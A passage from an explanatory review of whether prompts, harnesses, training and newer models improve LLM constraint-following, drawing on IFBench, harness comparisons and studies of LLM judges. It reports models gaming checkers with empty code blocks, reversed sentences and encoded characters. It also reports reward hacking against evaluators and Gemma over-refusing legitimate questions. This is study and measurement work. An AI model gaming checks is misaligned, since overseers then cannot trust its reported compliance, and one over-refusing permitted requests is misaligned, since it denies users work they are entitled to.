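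Better prompts may also help more than the planning test suggests. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment in which models had to follow formatting rules while working on another demanding task. Compliance with all the rules at once fell sharply as rules were added, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored it to 90–100%. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite long lists of instructions into an organised checklist, which raised the share of individual constraints GPT-5-mini followed by 11 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still broke about two thirds of its instructions when there were 20. In *SWE-IF*, models followed instructions better when they received them over several rounds of editing than when they had to follow them all in one attempt, by around 8% on one of its two benchmarks.

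No single number of constraints is a model's limit, because the number depends on which constraints are tested. Vasileva adjusted the difficulty of the constraints in CSE in a pilot, aiming for ones that models would meet between 20% and 80% of the time on their own. In the full experiment, only two of the 15 models met even a single constraint at least 90% of the time. Success rates multiply across constraints, so the strict rate falls sharply after only a few hard ones. A model that met each constraint 98% of the time, regardless of how many it was given, would still meet all eight 85% of the time. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model than most of Vasileva's, on rules to replace one word with another in meaningless text. With as many as 37 or 38 rules, it still made 95% of the replacements correctly.

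More realistic tests are difficult for models too. AgentIF, a benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, takes its instructions from real agent applications, and the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of them. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a conversation benchmark published in November, the best of 14 models met every constraint in fewer than half of the program-checked tasks. A strong model had solved each of those tasks while the benchmark was being built, so models could produce such answers but did not do so reliably.

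For many companies, one or two extra constraints may be enough. Vasileva estimates that real systems typically combine two to six, and the shop has four. But her threshold, a strict rate of 50%, is far too low for most products. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, met 96% of constraints in lists of two, so its strict rate there was at least 92%. With six, its strict rate can't have been above its per-constraint rate of 85.8%. A shop that needs nine in ten replies to meet every constraint could trust GPT-5.5 with two constraints this hard, but not with six.

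### What training achieves

If the model sets the limit, changing its weights should achieve more than a scaffold does. IFBench is a useful test of this because Pyatkin and colleagues designed it to measure whether models can follow constraints they haven't practised. Many models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. They attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types and not the general skill. Some of the gap is probably due to difficulty, since the team also chose challenging constraints.

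They then trained models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes 16 answers to each request, a program rewards each answer for the constraints it meets, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The training requests used IFEval's constraints and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The table gives the results in percent for three small open models.

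| Model | IFEval: before | After | IFBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The models improved by 15 to 28 points on constraints that were not in their training, so they had learned something general. Training on requests with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on requests with up to three, even though IFBench requests have at most two.

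This training also made the models' answers worse. Yoon and colleagues repeated it on three small models, two of them with and without a reasoning mode. Across these five set-ups, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. *LIFT* (2026) identifies the same weakness in IFBench and its training set, which score the constraints but not the main task.

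Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, changes the reward to account for how likely the original model would have been to write the answer if the request had no constraints. An answer that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus if this likelihood falls between those of two reference answers that the original model wrote, one with the constraints and one without. An answer that is likelier than the unconstrained reference gets nothing, because repetitive text can also be very likely. With this reward, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6% and the quality rating stayed at 4.6, so more than half of the original gain had come from making the answers worse.

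A gain of about eight points without loss of quality is no larger than some scaffolds achieve. Self-correction added more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and best-of-5 added more for all three models Vasileva tried it on. The benchmarks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that training always achieves more. Training has a practical advantage because the trained model complies more often on its first attempt, while best-of-5 requires five replies and a checker for every request.

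Training can also improve how well models follow soft constraints. In AdvancedIF, a benchmark of expert-written conversations, a language model judges each answer against up to 20 criteria. According to Kutomanov's review, training with these judgements as the reward raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

Developers now build such training into ordinary models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes 14,000 training requests with constraints that Python code can check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench from a similar stage, and describes training a model to keep track of constraints that change during a conversation. A company that rents its model can't train it this way, but benefits when its supplier does.

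### Choosing a newer model

Switching models can improve constraint-following more than any scaffold tested in Vasileva's study. With the same output budget, GPT-5.2's strict pass rate fell below 50% at two constraints and GPT-5.5's at seven. Retries and self-correction typically raised that threshold by one or two constraints.

Tests with longer lists also show rapid progress. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, from 2025, asked models to include up to 500 given keywords in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Arize, a software company, reran the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models could follow roughly ten times as many instructions as models from a year earlier. Including keywords is an easy constraint, so models may have improved less on harder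 ones.

IFBench scores have risen too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 50% in 2025. Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, in November 2026 with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Some high scores may come from answers that meet the constraint but neglect the request, as DeepSeek's list of five numbers did.

A generally stronger model isn't always better at following instructions. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, published scores from May in which GPT-5.5 got 75.9% and the leading Claude models got between 54% and 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explains that developers put much of their training effort into coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following.

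The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 came second of 15 on CSE, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but both Gemini models beat it on IFBench by more than 18 points. This suggests that compliance is not a single ability. A team switching models to improve compliance should test the candidates on its own constraints, with a high enough output limit, because public rankings may be based on very different constraints.

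## The case that the effect depends on the model

Supporters of the fourth view argue that whether scaffolding helps depends on the model, so a gain on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another. Teams that switch models usually keep their scaffold, and in the supporters' view they then have to test it again.

Some earlier results fit this view. The added instruction that kept Llama 3.3 70B within its assigned scope made Gemma 3 27B refuse most legitimate questions. Asking a model to check its own reply helped DeepSeek V4 Pro but not Claude Opus 4.7.

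### One prompt, three models

The most direct test comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout requests on medical, legal and technical matters. Most of the requests left out something the model needed to know. The models worked under four system prompts:

- The control was a plain chatbot with no special instructions.
- The clarification prompt told the model to ask for missing information before it answered.
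- The planning prompt told the model to propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm it.
- The verification prompt told the model to say how certain it was, state its assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

Each combination of model and prompt was tested on 15 requests, which produced 180 transcripts in total. Two trained coders, who did not know which prompt had been used, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities, including how well it helped the user check the answer. When they disagreed, the lower score counted. The table shows the average scores for helping the user check the answer on the 12 requests that lacked information.

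| Model | Control | Clarification | Planning | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the verification prompt, all 12 of Claude's answers got full marks, while GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored highest with no scaffold and less than half as high with the prompt that asked for more help with checking. However, the differences between Llama's four scores could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063).

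An instruction to state assumptions and uncertainty is a soft constraint, so these scores come close to measuring compliance. The effect on Claude also depended on the prompt. The planning prompt raised its score for giving users control over the process from 0 to 1.50 but did not raise its score for helping them check, so Claude was not just writing fuller answers whenever it had a system prompt.

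GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because none of the scaffolds changed any of its scores by much. The paper illustrates the verification prompt with a conversation about taking potassium with a blood-pressure drug. GPT-4o gives its confidence, lists its assumptions and names a blood test that would settle the question, which earns a 2. The conversation was not part of the blinded test, but it suggests that GPT-4o can produce such answers. The flat scores could mean that GPT-4o usually doesn't follow the prompt, or that something in the set-up weakened the prompt's effect. Repeating the test with an instruction that GPT-4o reliably follows would help distinguish between these explanations.

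### A harness that only one model needed

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) compared a cheaper and a more expensive model on a programming task. Agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to build a product-search service from a detailed brief. The service had to validate requests, call a separate order system and, after a successful search, publish only the first product it found to a message channel.

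All the agents received the brief and basic project instructions. Half also got a harness of formal interface specifications, worked examples, and tools that tested the code while the agent was writing it. After each agent finished, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that the agent had never seen. A run succeeded only if the service started and passed all 178. Each model made ten runs with the harness and ten without. GPT-6 Sol, the more expensive model, ran at low reasoning effort.

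GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and all 10 with it. Sol succeeded in all 10 either way, but with the harness it used 10.5 times as many tokens, took almost 20 minutes instead of 7, and cost $2.68 per run instead of $0.41. Luna with the harness cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

The improvement in Luna is very unlikely to be luck. If the harness made no difference, a split as uneven as 3 successes without it and 10 with it would occur about three times in a thousand. Ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence that Luna with the harness is as reliable as Sol, because a model that succeeds 75% of the time would pass ten runs in a row about 6% of the time.

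Luna's failed runs came close to passing. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment by an AI agent called Foma, each passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. In one kind of failure, the service returned an error after a timeout instead of a link for checking on the order later. In another, the messages had an extra header that broke the agreed format. In a third, the code looked for a password under the name ORDER_API_API_KEY when the system supplied ORDER_API_KEY.

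Mistakes like these make it hard to tell which part of the harness helped. An agent can learn from a formal specification with examples what a timeout should return, even if nothing tests the code afterwards. The harnessed agents had both more information and more checking, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. A third group with the specifications and examples but no testing tools would separate them. Jain founded Specmatic, which sells specification tools, and so has a commercial interest in the result, though the figures for Sol are not favorable to the product.

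The experiment measures whether the software works. It is closer to a test of compliance than most coding benchmarks, because the brief spelled out what the service should do and a single broken requirement failed the run. But it covers only one new service, with an unusually detailed brief. Sol's score of 10 out of 10 left no room for improvement, and the harness might have helped it on a harder task.

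A simpler option for a company that already has acceptance tests is to rerun bare Luna until it produces an acceptable service, which would take 3.3 attempts on average. For models like Sol, *Harnesses pay where models vary* reports that Jain now recommends running the acceptance tests once at the end, though he has not yet measured this arrangement.

### The prompting inversion

A constraint that helps one model can harm its successor. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) compared two prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The simple prompt asked the model to think step by step. The stricter one, "Sculpting", also told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without common sense or outside knowledge.

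GPT-4o scored higher with the strict prompt than with the simple one (97% versus 93% on 100 problems), but GPT-5 scored lower (94.0% versus 96.4% on 1,317 problems). Khan calls this reversal the "prompting inversion".

Khan's examples suggest why the effect differs between models. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 people, and the bags cost $2 each. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice and got $18. With the strict prompt, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 and correctly got $24. GPT-5 rarely made this kind of mistake with the simple prompt, and Khan found that the strict prompt's rules made it read problems too literally.

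The evidence that the strict prompt hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results differed between the prompts on only four problems out of 100. All four favoured the strict prompt, but chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. The scoring program may also have contributed to the gain. It looked first for the label "Final Answer:", which only the strict prompt required, and if a reply had no label or box around the answer, it took the last number. It would therefore read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Any such errors would favour the strict prompt, so they can't explain GPT-5's loss of 31 problems, which is also too large to put down to chance.

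These scores measure correct answers, and a model can follow the rules and still answer incorrectly. If GPT-5 went wrong because it took the rules too literally, it may have followed them better than GPT-4o did. In that case, a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the prompt had stopped working, when the rules were at fault.

Newer models do not always do worse with detailed instructions. In danluu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, agents had to write a program for the Zstd compression format from its published specification. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to use a particular testing technique mostly made its programs worse. For example, when told to test its program with random inputs, it generated many that exercised the same few parts of the code. GPT-6 Astra used the technique properly and found real bugs. It solved the Zstd task more than 99%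 of the time with almost any instructions, which was too often to tell whether better testing produced better programs. On a harder task involving an email protocol, with 80 runs per instruction, some techniques did somewhat better than no instruction but cost more.

### When a small model can't use the scaffold

Two small studies suggest that a scaffold helps only if the model is already skilled enough to use it. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) tested a prompt that made models compare what they believed with a supplied document before answering from it. On 100 questions, they report a gain of 11.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt alone had no significant effect on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters; *p* = 0.08), and fine-tuning alone added little. Together they raised its score by 17.7 points on 500 questions, apparently because the training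 taught the model to carry out the procedure the prompt described.

The reported gain for GPT-4o is probably too high. A gain of 11.8 points to 85.3% implies a starting score of 73.5%, its score on the larger set of 500 questions. The paper also gives a score of 78% on the first 100 questions, and starting from that score, the gain would be about 7 points. The scores measure factual accuracy. All three researchers work for the companies behind the method.

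Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, reports on a set of scaffolds that combined structured prompts, demands for verification and format rules. The same scaffolds made one small open model more accurate, had no effect on a second and made a third less accurate. This study too measures correct answers. It covers only a handful of models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and Ruddell calls the group preliminary. It shows that opposite effects can occur, but not how common they are.

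### Native and generic harnesses

Coding agents provide a larger test. Developers often offer a native harness, built for their own models, while a generic harness works with any model. If scaffolds have to fit the model, moving a model from its native harness to a generic one should lower its performance, and by more for some models than for others. The comparisons below measure whether agents solved programming tasks, not whether they obeyed instructions.

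In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (November 2026), micjm analysed figures for 13 models published by Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run each model in its native harness and in a generic one that offered only a command line. The table gives the three largest losses and the three best results from switching to the generic harness. The index is Artificial Analysis' measure of general ability.

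| Model | Index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index accounted for about 30% of the variation, and a trend this strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty (*p* = 0.051). Ability is not the whole explanation, because GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. In its native harness, Terra also solved more tasks than Opus 5.5, which did better without one. The developer may matter as much as ability, since OpenAI models had the two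 largest losses and Anthropic models had the two best results. If OpenAI trains its models more closely with its own harness, they would lose more outside it, whatever their ability.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared native and neutral harnesses on 80 private tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The native harness was 1.25 points worse for Claude and 1.25 points better for GPT-5.5, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. But Claude's native harness was 9 points worse on the 61 tasks in existing software projects and almost 24 points better on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test, but it suggests that the effect may depend on the kind of task as well as the model.

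Some apparent differences between harnesses are noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs without changing anything. Switching harnesses changed about as many results as repeating a run did. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, reports that on the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of results that changed was 13% in both cases.

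A few combinations of model and harness did stand out. OpenCode, an open-source harness, was 8 to 9 points worse than its rivals with one model and 14 points better with another. Liu and Han conclude that which harness is better depends on the model. Their results also show that a single run is poor evidence for this view, because ordinary variation between runs can produce an apparent interaction between model and scaffold, and only repeated runs can show how large that variation is.

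### Do weaker models gain more?

Some of the evidence fits a simple rule, that scaffolds help weak models and strong ones don't need them. Luna's ten successes and the trend in Ramp's figures both support it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also cites an experiment on four open models in which planning was "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" and mainly saved money for stronger ones.

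But the strong model gained most in the Oxford test, and GPT-4o and Gemini gained from a reasoning prompt that did little for Phi. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models as agents on chains of requests on the same software project, using a minimal harness and three with more tools. None of those three raised any model's share of completed chains. The small model GLM-5.3-Flash did worse in all three, by up to 29 points, and its regression rate, which measures how often new work breaks something that worked before, rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 mostly stayed within 5 points of their minimal-harness scores.

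Strong models can also gain a great deal from scaffolding. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in a neutral harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. The comparison covers only one model, so it can't show that a weaker one would have gained less, but a 37-point gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models no longer need scaffolds.

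Any scaffold can repair some of a model's failures and spoil some of its successes, so the formula for revision loops applies to all scaffolds. If *p* is the bare model's success rate, *r* the share of its failures that the scaffold repairs and *s* the share of its successes that it spoils, the gain is (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*. A weaker model has more failures to repair, but it may also be worse at using the scaffold, which makes *r* smaller and *s* larger. No simple rule therefore relates a model's strength to its gain. The table shows three invented models.

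| Model | Succeeds without scaffold (*p*) | Failures repaired (*r*) | Successes spoiled (*s*) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 10% | +6 |
| Middling | 60% | 60% | 5% | +21 |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 5% | −1 |

Models of middling ability gain most because they still fail often and are able to use the help. Luna, for example, failed seven of ten runs, each time coming close to success. GLM-5.3-Flash also failed often, but the extra tools made it break more of what worked. GPT-5 started at 96.4% on the mathematics problems, so even perfect rules could have added only 3.6 points.

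Claude's result in the Oxford test fits the same formula, because *p* refers to a particular requirement, not to general ability. Claude is a strong model, but without the verification prompt it scored only 0.42 out of 2 for helping users check its answers, while Llama scored 1.25, so Claude had more room to improve. A strong model has little to gain from a scaffold only if it already does what the scaffold requires. Even the best model may not follow a company's own constraints, such as offering store credit before a refund, until someone tells it to.

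### Effects that carry over between models

The fourth view is weaker for scaffolds that address a problem all models share. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the context (the text a model can read at once) filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a very small context, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Lewis then used the same harness, unchanged, on three models of different designs, and it helped all three. Any model performs worse when it runs out of context, so a fix for that is likely to work across models.

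Harnesses can also have their own typical faults. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. In each harness, both models failed in much the same ways. In OpenCode, for instance, agents tended to get stuck in idle loops or run out of time. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

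Enforcement depends least on the model. Yu and colleagues' airline rules sharply reduced violations with both Gemma and Llama, but task success rose far more with Llama. A shop that changes models should therefore retest whether the new model offers Dana store credit when the gate blocks the payment, and whether its replies still sound warm.

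## Whether a higher score means better compliance

All four views rely on scores, and a score can rise for reasons other than better compliance. The scaffold may change what the test measures, or a gap in the checker may let answers pass that break the constraints. The verifier inside the scaffold may also be the grader, so answers it wrongly accepts count as successes. Even answers that obey every constraint may be worse in other ways.

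### When the scaffold changes the test

The most detailed evidence comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which analyses 60,112 scored answers from six models. It doesn't measure constraint-following. Its four benchmarks test for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Gringras calls the desired answer "safe" in each case, and the bare models gave it 75.9% of the time. The same models also answered the questions in three scaffolds:

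- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the draft, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call and combine the results.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

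Map-reduce therefore seems to make models less safe, but three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the sub-questions rarely received the answer options. Gringras traced the text passed between calls and found options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that came next. The final call received the full question again, but had to choose an option using partial answers usually written without the options.

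Gringras then put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. The table gives the share of safe answers in percent.

| Model | Bare | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

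Across the five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss, though Llama recovered nothing. Some of the recovery may come from the new prompt, which also told the model to consider the options. A smaller comparison also suggests that missing text caused much of the loss. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in one from the software library LangChain, which includes the original question in every call.

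The format of a question affects scores even without a scaffold. Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points for sycophancy, 5.7 for truthfulness and 4.8 for bias, but lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 9.2. The best model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an LLM graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

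Grading can matter just as much. On the over-refusal benchmark, Gringras compared an LLM judge with a simpler rule that looked for typical refusal keywords. Scaffolded models write longer answers with more visible reasoning, which the keyword rule tended to misclassify. Using that rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one DeepSeek score fell 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose 3.6 under the judge. Unreadable answers are another source of error. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if such answers counted as failures and by 10.7 if Gringras left them out.

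The effect of scaffolding also varies widely between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. Gringras reports that scaffold choice explains just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice. The 0.5% covers only a scaffold's average effect, so opposite changes like these cancel out. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested, but the main result doesn't depend on Opus, since the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points without it.

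None of these scaffolds was designed to improve constraint-following, so the results don't measure how much a revision loop helps. But they show that a scaffold can unintentionally alter a test, and tests of constraints are vulnerable to this too. In Vasileva's benchmark of stacked constraints, models had to put their answer between two tags, and the scoring program read only the text inside. If the tags were missing, it scored the whole reply, including any working. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time. A scaffold that only extracted the model's final answer could therefore raise its score, even if the answer met no more constraints than before.

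### Answers that satisfy only the checker

A program tests only what its author thought to specify. Vasileva audited the replies that had passed and found that models had exploited several gaps. One constraint asked for code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passes the blocks were empty, with nothing between the opening and closing marks. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Models passed this constraint 67% of the time, so only about 12% of replies passed with something in the blocks.

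Another constraint required sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. In 19.4% of the passes, models copied sentences in reverse to make the counts match. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passes, and the Claude models in 8% or less of theirs. In ten replies, models evaded a ban on repeated words by writing characters as codes, so the program did not detect the repetition.

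Some of this comes from the test's design. An essay on renewable energy doesn't need code, so an empty block may be the most sensible response to a pointless rule. Real users usually have a reason for their constraints, which makes it easier for the model to infer what they want. Vasileva also argues that the loopholes don't explain her main result, because compliance collapsed in the same way for easy, medium and hard sets of constraints.

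Loopholes are a greater problem when a scaffold selects replies by whether they pass a check. Suppose 10% of a model's replies meet a constraint properly and another 10% pass through a loophole. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%, up from 20%. If the scaffold keeps the first reply that passes, half of the replies it keeps will have used the loophole. The reported pass rate therefore rises by 47 percentage points, but proper compliance rises by only 24, from 10% to 34%.

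A revision loop could make this worse. If the feedback is that two code blocks are missing, the quickest fix is to add two empty ones. A developer can require some text inside each block, but first has to discover the problem by reading some of the replies that passed.

### When the checker is also the grader

LLM judges make both random and systematic errors, and both look like progress when the judge inside a loop also grades the results. The loop described earlier raised the number of good answers from 600 to 730 out of 1,000, using a judge that rejects 80% of bad drafts and 25% of good ones. The table shows the scores two graders would give, assuming that the loop's judge repeats its verdict on unchanged answers and makes errors at its usual rates on rewritten ones.

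| Share of answers that pass | Before the loop | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 60.0% | 73.0% | 13.0 |
| Graded by the loop's own judge | 53.0% | 77.8% | 24.8 |
| Graded by a separate judge, equally accurate | 53.0% | 60.2% | 7.2 |

The gain measured by the loop's judge is almost twice the real gain. Bad drafts that the judge accepted still count as successes, and every answer it rejected gets another chance to pass. Even if revision changed only the wording and made no answer better or worse, the judge's score would rise from 53% to 71%.

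A separate judge whose mistakes fall on different answers understates the gain. If *d* is the share of bad answers it rejects and *f* the share of good answers it rejects, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (d - f) \times \text{true gain}$$

Here *d* − *f* is 0.55, so a true gain of 13 points is measured as about 7. Anyone who has measured the judge's error rates on human-labelled answers can divide the measured gain by *d* − *f* to estimate the true gain. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's blind spots, and it is more likely to share them if both are the same model.

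*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examined a loop in which one model both wrote and rated essays, while people rated the same essays by the same criteria. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean that the model's ratings diverge from the human ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model during training when an evaluator approved its solutions. Late in training, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this. A scaffold doesn't change the weights and runs for only a few rounds, so it should exploit its judge's errors less, but a small set of answers with known labels would be a simple safeguard there too.

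For this reason, the gains from Purpura and colleagues' rewritten lists, DeCRIM's near-perfect critic and the named failures in *RefineBench* are probably too high. Sharing an exact checker, such as a word counter for the clinical system's 75-word limit, is much less of a problem, because a program that counts words correctly is correct both in the loop and in the final grading. But a shared program can still have loopholes, and using it twice won't reveal them.

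### How accurately judges score constraints

These errors distort results more with some judges than with others. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee and colleagues had each judge grade the same answers five times. The share of constraints whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B. With reasoning, Haiku's verdicts agreed with the human labels slightly more often, but the share that changed rose to 14%. Judges also tended to be generous. When people had marked a constraint as partly met, judges more often called it met than partly met.

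The choice of judge can affect a score more than the choice of scaffold. In *RubricEval*, Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from Qwen2.5 7B. When the judges checked all the requirements in one pass without explaining their verdicts, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of requirements as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. Two teams testing the same scaffold with different judges could therefore publish very different scores.

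Having judges check one requirement at a time and give reasons narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. It also made them more accurate, with GPT-4.1 rising from 63% to 82% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The drawback is that each requirement needs a separate call.

Even strong models can judge compliance poorly. On the hard cases in *RubricEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, GPT-5.1 72% and o3 85%, though o3 had helped set the reference labels. GPT-4o had particular trouble with requirements about order, which a program can often check. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) points out that many tests of judges use labels generated by models or scripts and never verified by a person, so some published accuracy figures may be wrong.

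### When obeying makes the answer worse

An answer that genuinely meets a constraint, as confirmed by an accurate judge, can still leave the user worse off. Many companies tell their assistants always to give an answer. In one experiment, 11 models worked on 291 tasks that tested whether they could recognise unanswerable questions, ambiguous questions and faulty solutions. The prompt included a short instruction to answer every question with a letter and never claim "insufficient information". Eight of the 11 models invented answers to questions they would otherwise have recognised as unanswerable. Accuracy fell by 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 for GPT-5.4, even though the rest of the prompt was harmless.

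Those invented answers would get a perfect compliance score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy barely changed, would fail because it still declined the unanswerable questions despite the rule. A company that chose its model by compliance with this instruction would end up with one that misleads its customers.

Instructions inside a scaffold can have a similar effect. Gringras added several rounds of review to models' answers to 300 questions on social bias, and varied the strength of the review instructions. Review that pressed models hard to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions where the passage stated the answer, where the share of replies saying that the answer was unknown rose from 9% to 32%. Such a reply is never biased, so a grader looking only for bias would approve it. A mild review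 with the same number of calls changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the number of calls did not cause the loss.

When the review checked for common misconceptions instead, accuracy on the truthfulness questions rose for all six models, by up to 19 points for Llama. Whether a constraint improves or harms an answer therefore depends on what it requires.

*SciMIF* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B the same science questions with and without added requirements, and both models were generally more accurate without them. *SciIF* (2026), which also used science questions, found that answers that met their constraints were usually correct, although many correct answers broke constraints. These results are compatible because a model is more likely to get both the science and the constraints right on an easy question. Compliance and correctness can therefore go together even if adding a constraint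 lowers accuracy. To measure how a constraint affects accuracy, a test has to compare the same question with and without it, as *SciMIF* did.

An overall score can also stay almost the same while compliance improves on some constraints and worsens on others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning improved compliance with constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counts, but worsened compliance with exact local ones, where a single stray token causes a failure. Qwen3's overall score fell only slightly, although many individual results changed. A shop that mainly needs an exact refund code could be worse off after such a change, even if the overall score barely moves.

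### A fair test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a revision loop improves its replies. It can avoid most of these problems with the following design:

1. Before collecting any results, write down the main score, how to treat unreadable replies and the smallest gain worth having. Gringras did this publicly, and it exposed a departure from the plan. An earlier version of the study had used the keyword rule instead of the LLM judge named in the plan.
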